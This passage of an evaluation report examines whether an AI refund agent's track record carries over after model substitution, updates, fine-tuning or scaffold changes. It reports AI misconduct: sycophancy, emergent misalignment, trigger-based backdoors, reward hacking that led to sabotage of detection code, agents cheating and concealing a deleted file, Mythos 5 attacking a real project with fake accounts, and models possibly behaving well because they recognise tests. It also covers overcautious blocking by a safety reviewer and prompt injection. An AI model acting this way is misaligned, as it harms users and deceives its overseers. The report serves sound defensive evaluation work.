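Repeating a weak test can help. If each test has a 33% chance of catching the substitution, five independent tests have an 86% chance of catching it at least once. Repetition also makes false alarms more likely. On short answers, the worst-affected honest host set off 3.5% of tests, which would mean a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in five. But repetition doesn't help in the last row, where the host serves an older release of the same model and the detection rate is 0%. Even when a quarter of the long answers came from that older release, the test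 caught it at most 7% of the time. The retailer is quite likely to encounter this kind of substitution. The test also requires the weights of the advertised model, so it can't be used on a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

The method in Zhang, Zhang and Qin's *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) needs only the service's text output. An auditor asks the service for random digits or coin flips, which language models produce with characteristic biases, and trains a program to recognise each model's biases from samples collected at a trusted host. A trial run shows how many requests the audit will need. When a substitute model answered 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. These figures cover only pairs of models that were different enough to qualify. The method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same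 model, because the hosts differed in quantization and low-level software. A retailer that moves its agent to another host will therefore probably set off an alarm, even if the weights are nominally the same.

All these tests depend on the vendor treating test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest vendor could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The retailer can make this harder by using ordinary refund requests as its prompts. The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested several of these and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official model's. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study, about 46% of the resold services failed an identity check.

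*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing a test does not certify that the reseller is serving the right model, since the test covers only the sampled answers. An alarm does not mean that the agent now handles refunds worse, either. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the difference between services explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on coding problems. The sensible response to an alarm is to mark every refund since the last clean test as coming from an uncertain version. The retailer's reset rules determine whether the agent should also lose permissions.

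### Abandoning a bad record and spending a good one

The retailer could also hire someone else's finished refund agent in an online market, where the owner shows a long record of satisfied customers. That owner might have a reason to make the record misleading. If a new identity costs almost nothing, an owner whose agent has cheated customers can start again under another name. An owner with an excellent record can also use it to attract valuable work, then take the money and disappear.

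Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem among people on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. When anyone can return under a new name, other participants can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a returning cheat. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a reputation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation, so honest newcomers have to put up with poor treatment because of the cheats.

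*Tempting the Agent*, an economic model from autumn 2026, applies this idea to markets for AI agents. It treats the agent and its owner as a single decision-maker who wants as much money as possible. In its simplest version, reputation changes so slowly that an honest agent's volume of business stays constant. Let v be the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in each period, f the share it earns in fees, and θ the share it could steal. β is how much a dollar in the next period is worth today. Honest work then earns

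f × v × (1 + β + β² + …) = f × v / (1 − β)

Cheating earns θ × v once. The owner then pays a cost κ to re-enter the market and starts again with very little business. As the agent's reputation grows, v grows, and the value of honest work grows faster than the value of cheating only if

θ < f / (1 − β)

When this condition fails, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, because customers entrust the agent with more money that it could steal.

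The model's baseline figures are a 6% fee, a 70% share that the agent could steal, and a re-entry cost equal to 5% of the largest possible volume. If that volume is $100,000 per period, re-entry costs $5,000 and a fresh identity attracts $1,000 of business. With β = 0.9, honest work at full volume is worth $6,000 / 0.1 = $60,000. Cheating brings in $70,000, minus $5,000 for re-entry, plus about $500 for honest work under the new name, which comes to $65,500. The same calculation gives the other rows:

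| Business per period | β | Deposit | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.9 | none | $12,000 | $9,500 |
| $100,000 | 0.9 | none | $60,000 | $65,500 |
| $100,000 | 0.95 | none | $120,000 | $66,100 |
| $100,000 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $54,000 | $45,500 |

With β = 0.9 and no deposit, the owner does better by staying honest until the business reaches about $44,600 per period, and by cheating after that. A customer who looked only at the record would trust the agent most when it had become most dangerous. The third row shows how much the owner's patience matters. An owner who expects to leave the market soon has a low β, and customers can't detect such plans from a long clean record.

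### Deposits, entry costs and accountable owners

In the last row of the table, the owner places a deposit of 20% of the business and loses it if they cheat. The calculation assumes that tying up this money costs the owner 3% of the deposit per period. The deposit reverses the decision, but it also makes honest work less profitable. *Tempting the Agent* finds that larger deposits lead honest owners to put less effort into the quality of their service, so it recommends the smallest deposit that still prevents cheating. The model assumes that an owner who cheats always loses the deposit. In a real market, somebody has to discover and prove the theft, which may be difficult when an agent wrongly pays a few hundred small refunds to the owner's friends.

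Raising the entry cost would also deter cheating in the example, but it would have to rise from $5,000 to more than $10,500 to protect customers who entrust the agent with $100,000 per period. Because the fee is fixed and the possible theft grows with the business, it deters small thefts better than large ones. Honest newcomers also have to pay it, and some will never earn enough to recover it. A market can discourage cheating at less expense to newcomers by making cheats lose their entire old record. In the model's simulations, owners had reason to cheat in more situations when they could keep the old identity and part of its reputation.

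The third remedy is to require an identifiable person or company behind every agent. *Tempting the Agent* distinguishes an identity in the market's software from an economic identity that somebody can hold responsible. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, supplies only the first. If the retailer can sue the owner, a court can order the owner to return the $70,000 and pay damages, which removes most of the gain from cheating. Cheating also puts the owner's other business at risk, and renaming the agent no longer helps. This protection is weaker if the owner is a shell company registered last week, or is in a country where the retailer can't realistically sue.

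For a refund agent, an accountable company seems the best of the three, because its liability can grow with the damage and it does not have to lock up money in advance. A deposit is a reasonable substitute when the owner is anonymous or hard to sue. Neither prevents honest mistakes. A reputable owner may not know that its vendor has just changed the model, so the retailer should still ask for the configuration's fingerprint and recent test results.

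## How much conduct changes when the model is updated or fine-tuned

A new model that makes fewer errors overall can still fail on refunds that the old one handled correctly. If the retailer's checks show that the vendor has switched the model, the developer will probably describe the new version as better, but the head of customer service can't conclude from this that an agent with 4,600 clean refunds has become even safer.

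### How a better model can add errors

A less reliable refund agent might decide 950 of 1,000 test cases correctly before an update and 970 after it, raising its accuracy from 95% to 97%. If 20 of the 30 cases it now gets wrong are ones it used to get right, these regressions make up 2% of all cases, and the update must have fixed 40 of the 50 old errors.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
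|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Two thirds of the new version's errors are on cases that the old version handled correctly. In general,

new accuracy = old accuracy − regressions + repairs

so the two accuracy figures reveal only the difference between repairs and regressions. In this example the regressions could be anything from 0% to 3% of cases. At 3%, every error the new version makes would be a new one.

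A clerk who has worked with the old version long enough to recognise the 50 difficult cases might check only those. Before the update, the clerk would catch every error. Afterwards, the clerk would catch the 10 errors that remain among the difficult cases but miss the 20 regressions, which are among refunds that nobody checks. The number of errors that reach customers would rise from none to 20, even though the agent had become more accurate.

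*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies this effect through experiments in which people learned when to rely on an AI adviser. An update that made the adviser more accurate could still make the team perform worse if it introduced unfamiliar errors. The paper proposes measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which in the example above is 930 out of 950, or about 98%.

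Early studies of language models found much larger regressions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less to requests to reason step by step. The older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over the same months. An operator's carefully tuned instructions can therefore lose their effect when the model changes.

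Developers can train a new model to avoid some regressions. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), cited by Kang and colleagues, trained small add-ons that pushed a new model towards keeping its predecessor's correct answers. This removed up to 40% of the regressions in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

These models are old now, and newer ones make fewer errors of this simple kind. But recent evidence still shows large movements in both directions beneath a steady average. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models, working on hacking exercises, had reached the real internet by mistake and attacked real systems. Its researchers took the records of three incidents, restarted various models just before the harmful step, and counted how often each model did not go ahead on its next turn. The approximate rates for three of the models were:

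| Incident replayed | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious software package | 80% | 100% | 85% |
| A research model breaks into outside systems | 25% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | 48% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both held back about 50% of the time on average, so a buyer who saw only the average would miss how the update changed the model's conduct. Opus 5 held back every time in one situation and almost never in another. In the second situation, the Opus models show no steady trend across versions, since Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time and Opus 4.7 almost never. Anthropic cautions that these restarts cover a single turn and begin after another model has already acted, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would get into such a situation by themselves.

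The refund agent's record makes it easy to look for regressions. The clerk found no serious error in its 4,600 cases, so if the retailer replays them with the new model, any serious error is a regression. The retailer should also rerun the old model, because its word choice is partly random and it may have been lucky the first time. But the replay only tests the kinds of conduct that those cases bring out, and the best-known bad update of recent years changed a kind of conduct that its developer's tests did not measure.

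### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The model kept the name GPT-4o, although OpenAI had already issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier. To make such an update, OpenAI trains the model on good example answers, then has it write its own answers and adjusts the weights to favour those that score highly. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and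 fresher data.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation of the model's flattery, from 29 April, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI later said that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but that it believed the changes together had weakened the main signal holding flattery in check. The later account is more worrying for anyone who relies on component tests, because it means that changes that test well separately can be harmful in combination.

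OpenAI had four kinds of check, and the update got through all of them:

- **Standard test sets** for mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked flattery.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do with the model, so they were looking for a different problem.
- **A trial with a small number of users** went well, because the users liked the model. Their approval was close to the very thing that had distorted the training.
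- **Expert testers** came nearest. Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone than with flattery as such.

OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty model for about four days. A retailer using the model to handle 300 refunds a day would have processed about 1,200 in that time, while the model was more inclined to agree with customers who complained.

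OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since said that it will explain even small updates and that behaviour problems can now block a launch. OpenAI had kept the old version ready to restore and watched the new one closely from the first day. For a retailer, those two precautions would have limited the harm even though no test before the launch had predicted it.

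### Narrow training with wide effects

The retailer can also change the model's weights itself, by fine-tuning the model on past refund cases. This could affect how the model handles work other than refunds. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) found that training on one narrow task can alter a model's conduct on unrelated tasks.

"Emergent Misalignment" (Betley et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole. The researchers asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed hostile aims or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger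 set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Two comparison groups help to explain the effect. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the effect. Nor did models change this way when trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on the conduct that the examples imply, since the assistant secretly harms the user in the original examples but does what the user wants in the security class examples.

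The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. These models gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time when the trigger was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. An operator who didn't know the trigger could test such a model thousands of times and find almost nothing wrong.

Later work reproduced the finding with other models and datasets. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in three families of open models, including one model with only half a billion parameters. The version of the original study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50%.

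MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) looked for the same thing in conditions closer to a developer's real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had actually used. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. Asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. This is perhaps the most important result of the series for a retailer, because a new model's polite answers to test questions would have been a poor guide to how it handles money.

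These rates may not apply directly to a refund agent, because the researchers chose or built their training material to be bad, and the 20% figure comes from questions they picked because the answers were striking. The effect also varies between models. In the original study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. The effect can sometimes be reversed with little training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that training an affected model on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

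Harmless training data can also have side effects, though usually milder ones. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following examples made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The retailer's own data falls between the two. Most of its past cases are presumably honest. But if some clerks turned away valid claims with invented excuses, those cases resemble the insecure code, because in both a helper harms the person it is serving and hides it. The retailer should remove such cases before training. It should also test the fine-tuned model on more than refunds, for example on how it answers privacy complaints or responds to a customer in distress, and compare its answers with those the model gave before fine-tuning.

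### Cheating rates within one developer's range

A retailer that knows only who made a new model might rely on the family's reputation. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives some idea of how reasonable that is. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

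| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, not the direct predecessor of Neon, so the gap may reflect size and price as well as generation. It still matters to the retailer, because a company that earned its record with Neon and then moved to Flash to save money would still be using a Gemini model from Google, but its rate of cheating would go from low to very high. Within the same generation, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

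Customers whose requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to 3.8 Flash would be unwise to assume that the two models behave alike. They may be worse off, depending on how much the older model cheated.

The same table gives some support for using a model's developer to predict how much it will cheat. OpenAI's two models cheated at almost the same rate, and Faisal reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But a low cheating rate isn't a reliable sign of good conduct in general, as a series of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows.

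### Replaying an attack with other models

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of AISI's hacking exercises. It submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. For the test, AISI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then examined whether other models would have done the same.

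For the replay, the researchers took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was using just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then had each of seven models continue from there in a simulation. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Only the newest Claude model, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

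They also built 100 new simulated exercises and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Models, older to newer | Rate of attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 | 8%, 1%, 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 | 60%, 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 0%, 7%, 32% |

The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more than their predecessors. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that rise in September, based on tests AISI ran before the model's public release. A customer would have been badly wrong to trust GPT-6 Astra because GPT-5.5 had a clean score, or to refuse Mythos 5.1 because of Mythos 5's attacks.

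GPT-5.5's clean score was a poor basis for predicting how its successors would behave. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The reasoning of the newer Claude models and the two newer OpenAI models mostly concerned the limits of the task or the harm they might do. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this might partly explain why attacks became more common as models became more capable. Restraint that comes from inability disappears when a new version gains the ability. For example, if a refund agent has never issued an improper voucher only because it couldn't work the voucher form, it may start issuing them after the next upgrade.

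The improvement among Claude models is also less certain than the table suggests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its written reasoning that the exercise was a test of its alignment (whether it would respect the limits of its task) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised that possibility much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, whereas AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

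Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view. On a test kept out of the training, it found that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning, meaning the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way permits the model to continue. The explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly right. But a retailer cares about what the agent does in routine work, when nothing looks like a test, and the results for the newer models are least informative about that.

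The size of the improvement depends on who built the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's figures were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Both organisations found that the newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, so that ordering seems fairly trustworthy. But a buyer cannot assume that the rates will hold in another hacking exercise, let alone in handling refunds.

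### One trait at a time

When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it judged the model's conduct to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's hacking exercises, however, Mythos 5 scored 60%, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. The release assessment was not necessarily careless. It combined many kinds of conduct into one verdict, and Anthropic admits it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. But Mythos 5 also achieved the best result to that date on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. That result would matter more than the hacking exercises to a retailer whose customers might write "approve this refund" in tiny letters on a receipt.

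A single update can also improve one trait and worsen another. Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders much less than Mythos 5, but Anthropic reports that it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to lie. That could be a serious regression for an agent that explains refusals to customers, even with fewer of the attacks that made the news.

Other traits have stayed much the same. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants in an AI lab would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested, three versions of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5. When AISI tested two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither attempted sabotage unprompted, though both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models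 had.

This is the best evidence here for letting a reputation carry over from one version to the next, because the same institute tested a whole series of models for the same conduct. But AISI acknowledges that the models may have recognised the tests and that it tried only a limited number of scenarios. Conduct that looks stable in the usual test may also be much less stable in a similar situation. When AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

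Bad behavior can also persist across models. All eight models in AISI's 100 exercises, including those that never attacked anyone, often investigated outside targets. A buyer can expect the next model to do the same, and should restrict that model's access to outside systems without waiting for another incident.

A model family's history is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for justifying skipped tests. If the retailer's new model comes from a developer whose last release flattered people, the retailer can start by testing how it responds to customers who are charming, angry or insistent but not owed any money. If the previous version agreed too readily to say false things, the retailer can check what the new one tells customers when its instructions contain a mistake. The developer may well have fixed both faults, and replaying a few hundred cases of each kind would show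 whether either is still common. Including other kinds of cases would give the retailer a chance of finding new faults caused by the update.

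## How much conduct changes when the scaffold changes

The retailer's agent could start handling refunds differently even if its weights stay the same. Staff can edit the agent's instructions, tools and settings on any working day, and many of these edits look too small to test.

### How the same weights produce different conduct

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word from the text so far, adds a word, and repeats. The weights determine how the model turns text into probabilities, but the scaffold supplies most of the text and determines what happens to the answer.

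Instructions have the most obvious effect. If the retailer changes "refund damaged items" to "refund items damaged in transit", the agent will start refusing customers whose kettles arrived intact and cracked a week later. Tools affect what the agent can find out. Without a courier's tracking tool, it can't check whether a parcel arrived, so it has to believe the customer or refuse the refund. The format of a tool's output matters too, because the model reads that output. An agent that takes the date 2/9 to mean 9 February instead of 2 September may reject a return as months late.

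Notes from the agent's memory also reach the model as text. The most text the model can take in at once is called its context limit. When a long complaint exceeds that limit, the scaffold has to cut or summarise something. If it cuts the customer's remark that a replacement has arrived, the agent may pay for goods that the retailer has already replaced.

The reasoning-effort setting influences how much the model reasons in writing before it answers. At low effort, the agent might propose a refund without checking the order date against the return deadline. Safeguards are often separate models that screen requests or proposed actions. They can block the main model's action or pass the request to another model, so the outcome can change even when the main model would have acted as before.

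### Swapping only the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports a controlled test of how much the scaffold matters on GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web and reading files. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, then ran five models with three scaffolds each, making three attempts per question. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third gave planning, acting and grading to separate agents. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

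On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although the researchers had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffolds. Using several agents worked better than the simple alternating scaffold for the Claude models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. A retailer that changes vendors therefore can't assume the scaffold that suited its old model will suit the new one.

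Coding agents show differences of similar size. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses public results on SWE-bench, a set of 500 real software problems:

| What differed between the results | Median gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| Scaffold, with the same model | 15.6 points |
| Model, with the same scaffold | 12.0 points |
| Only the date of submission | 5.4 points |

The last row shows roughly how much scores vary when neither the model nor the scaffold changes. The first two rows are less reliable than a controlled experiment because different teams submitted the results and chose which combinations to try.

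The gap may be narrower for newer models on this kind of task. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the GAIA result, because a good scaffold may have less to add once a model can solve most of the problems, and the harder GAIA questions left more room for improvement.

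### Whether the ranking of models survives

A company that picks the best model on a leaderboard hopes it will also be the best in the company's own scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank in different scaffolds, with higher scores for more similar rankings. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests them on websites. The second score is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58.

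*Coding Agents Have Converged* might seem to show more agreement. It fits a formula in which each scaffold adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, whatever the model:

score = overall average + scaffold effect + model effect

If the formula were exactly right, every scaffold would rank the models in the same order. It accounts for 98.9% of the variation in scores. But with 16 parameters and only 20 combinations of model and scaffold to fit, it could match the scores closely even if some scaffolds suited particular models.

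The test nearest to the refund agent's work is the retail part of τ-bench, in which simulated customers contact a shop's agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small trial on 15 tasks that changed only one scaffold setting. When the agent called its tools directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the equivalent of 11 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o each scored 10. When the agent alternated between reasoning and action, the scores fell to 8, 7 and 6 respectively. Scores could vary by about two tasks from one trial to the next, so the consistent fall is stronger evidence than the size of any one drop, and the small differences between models mean little.

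### The same score with different failures

An unchanged average can hide regressions after a change of scaffold, just as it can after a change of model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on 39 CORE-Bench tasks with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Because each scaffold solved 32, the results must divide as follows:

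| | OpenCode succeeded | OpenCode failed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent succeeded | 26 | 6 |
| CORE-Agent failed | 6 | 1 |

A company that moved from CORE-Agent to OpenCode would keep the same average but lose 6 of the 32 tasks its agent used to complete. Agents vary from run to run, so rerunning the same scaffold would probably have changed some of these outcomes too.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* examines this pattern across several benchmarks and calculates an 84% probability that changing the scaffold affects which tasks an agent solves more than changing the model does. For the retailer, this is more worrying than the differences in average scores, because a clerk's knowledge of which refunds the agent handles badly could be as out of date after a change of scaffold as after a change of model.

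### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The three changes that made Anthropic's coding agent worse in spring 2026 all left the weights alone. Anthropic gives these dates:

| Change | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning at every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
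| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because some users had waited so long for answers that the program appeared frozen, and its tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium effort. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on the new default, so they were using a less thorough agent without having chosen to.

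The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the program from those the public used.

The instruction to be brief set word limits for the agent's messages. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no problem. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Since this was one result among several, the true effect may be smaller. But few people would have expected a limit on message length to affect the quality of the code at all.

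Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files. InfoQ reports that she found the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her findings, but the retailer could use her method. If its agent began proposing refunds before opening the order, the retailer could see this in the log even while the clerk still found every decision correct.

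The model names stayed the same throughout. The three faults did not affect Anthropic's direct service for developers, so a retailer that had written its own scaffold could have used Opus 4.6 all spring without encountering them.

### A reviewer that blocked ordinary work

In July 2026 OpenAI had to reverse a change to the safeguards of its coding agent, Codex. When an action would exceed Codex's normal limits, a second agent can decide whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer reads a short record of the work and the exact request, then applies a written policy. Companies can write their own version.

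Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) dates that version's release to 9 July. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) reports that the release gave the reviewer a new prompt, which led it to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. Four days later, on 13 July, OpenAI restored the old policy in version 0.144.2, whose release note described the change as "rolling back a prompting regression". A developer could have seen when the change began and ended from a log of Codex versions, but not from the model's name.

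Users notice this kind of fault quickly because it stops them working. A reviewer that became too lenient would draw fewer complaints, and the agent would appear to work more smoothly. The retailer should therefore log every proposal its safeguards block and every payment they allow. A sudden fall in blocked proposals could mean that the agent has improved or that the safeguard has stopped working.

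### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model", so a customer might expect a record with one to count for the other. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos differs only in having more permissive safeguards.

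These safeguards can change which model answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate AI systems to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead, and Anthropic told the user each time. In more than 95% of sessions, Fable answered every request, and in those sessions it performed essentially as well as Mythos.

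The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) collected Anthropic's measurements of the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of scientific and engineering tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where its cybersecurity safeguards intervened, although the benchmark was not about cybersecurity.

The safeguards also had a small effect on conduct. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic inferred that Fable would be about as well aligned as Mythos because they shared a model. This was nearly right, but it left out the fallback models that also answer under Fable's name. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on, Fable came out slightly less aligned than Mythos because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

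In one test of prompt injection, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through a fallback model, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable itself gave. Paddo concludes that the fallback is the weak point. This may well be true, but the safeguards sent the fallback the requests that looked most dangerous, so Fable may have answered easier ones.

How much of one model's record applies to the other therefore depends on the request. Suppose Mythos handled the retailer's 4,600 clean refunds, and the retailer now moves the same instructions and tools to Fable. The record should apply well to refunds that Fable handles itself, but it provides no evidence about refunds that the safeguards pass to another model, perhaps because a customer is returning pool chemicals or says a security camera was hacked.

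If the retailer had earned the record with Fable instead, and 1% of the refunds had fallen back to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 would have handled only 46 of them. The 99% upper bound on its failure rate would then be just under 10%, compared with 0.1% for the whole record. If the retailer then moved to Mythos, Mythos would handle those cases itself, and the Fable record contains no examples of it doing so.

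The 5.2 safeguards may intervene more or less often than the earlier ones, so the retailer should count its own fallbacks. It could also send those refunds to a clerk. Similarly, Zhao and Zhao recommend that if an agent moves to a provider that lacks an ability a task needs, the agent should stop and say so instead of silently switching to another provider.

### Which changes have measurable effects

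Replacing the program that plans the agent's work and calls its tools has the largest measured effects. A retailer may want to do this just to save money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that one agent cost nine times as much as another, though their accuracies were only two points apart. General-purpose scaffolds were cheaper than specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they were also substantially less accurate. A change like this needs nearly as much testing as a new model.

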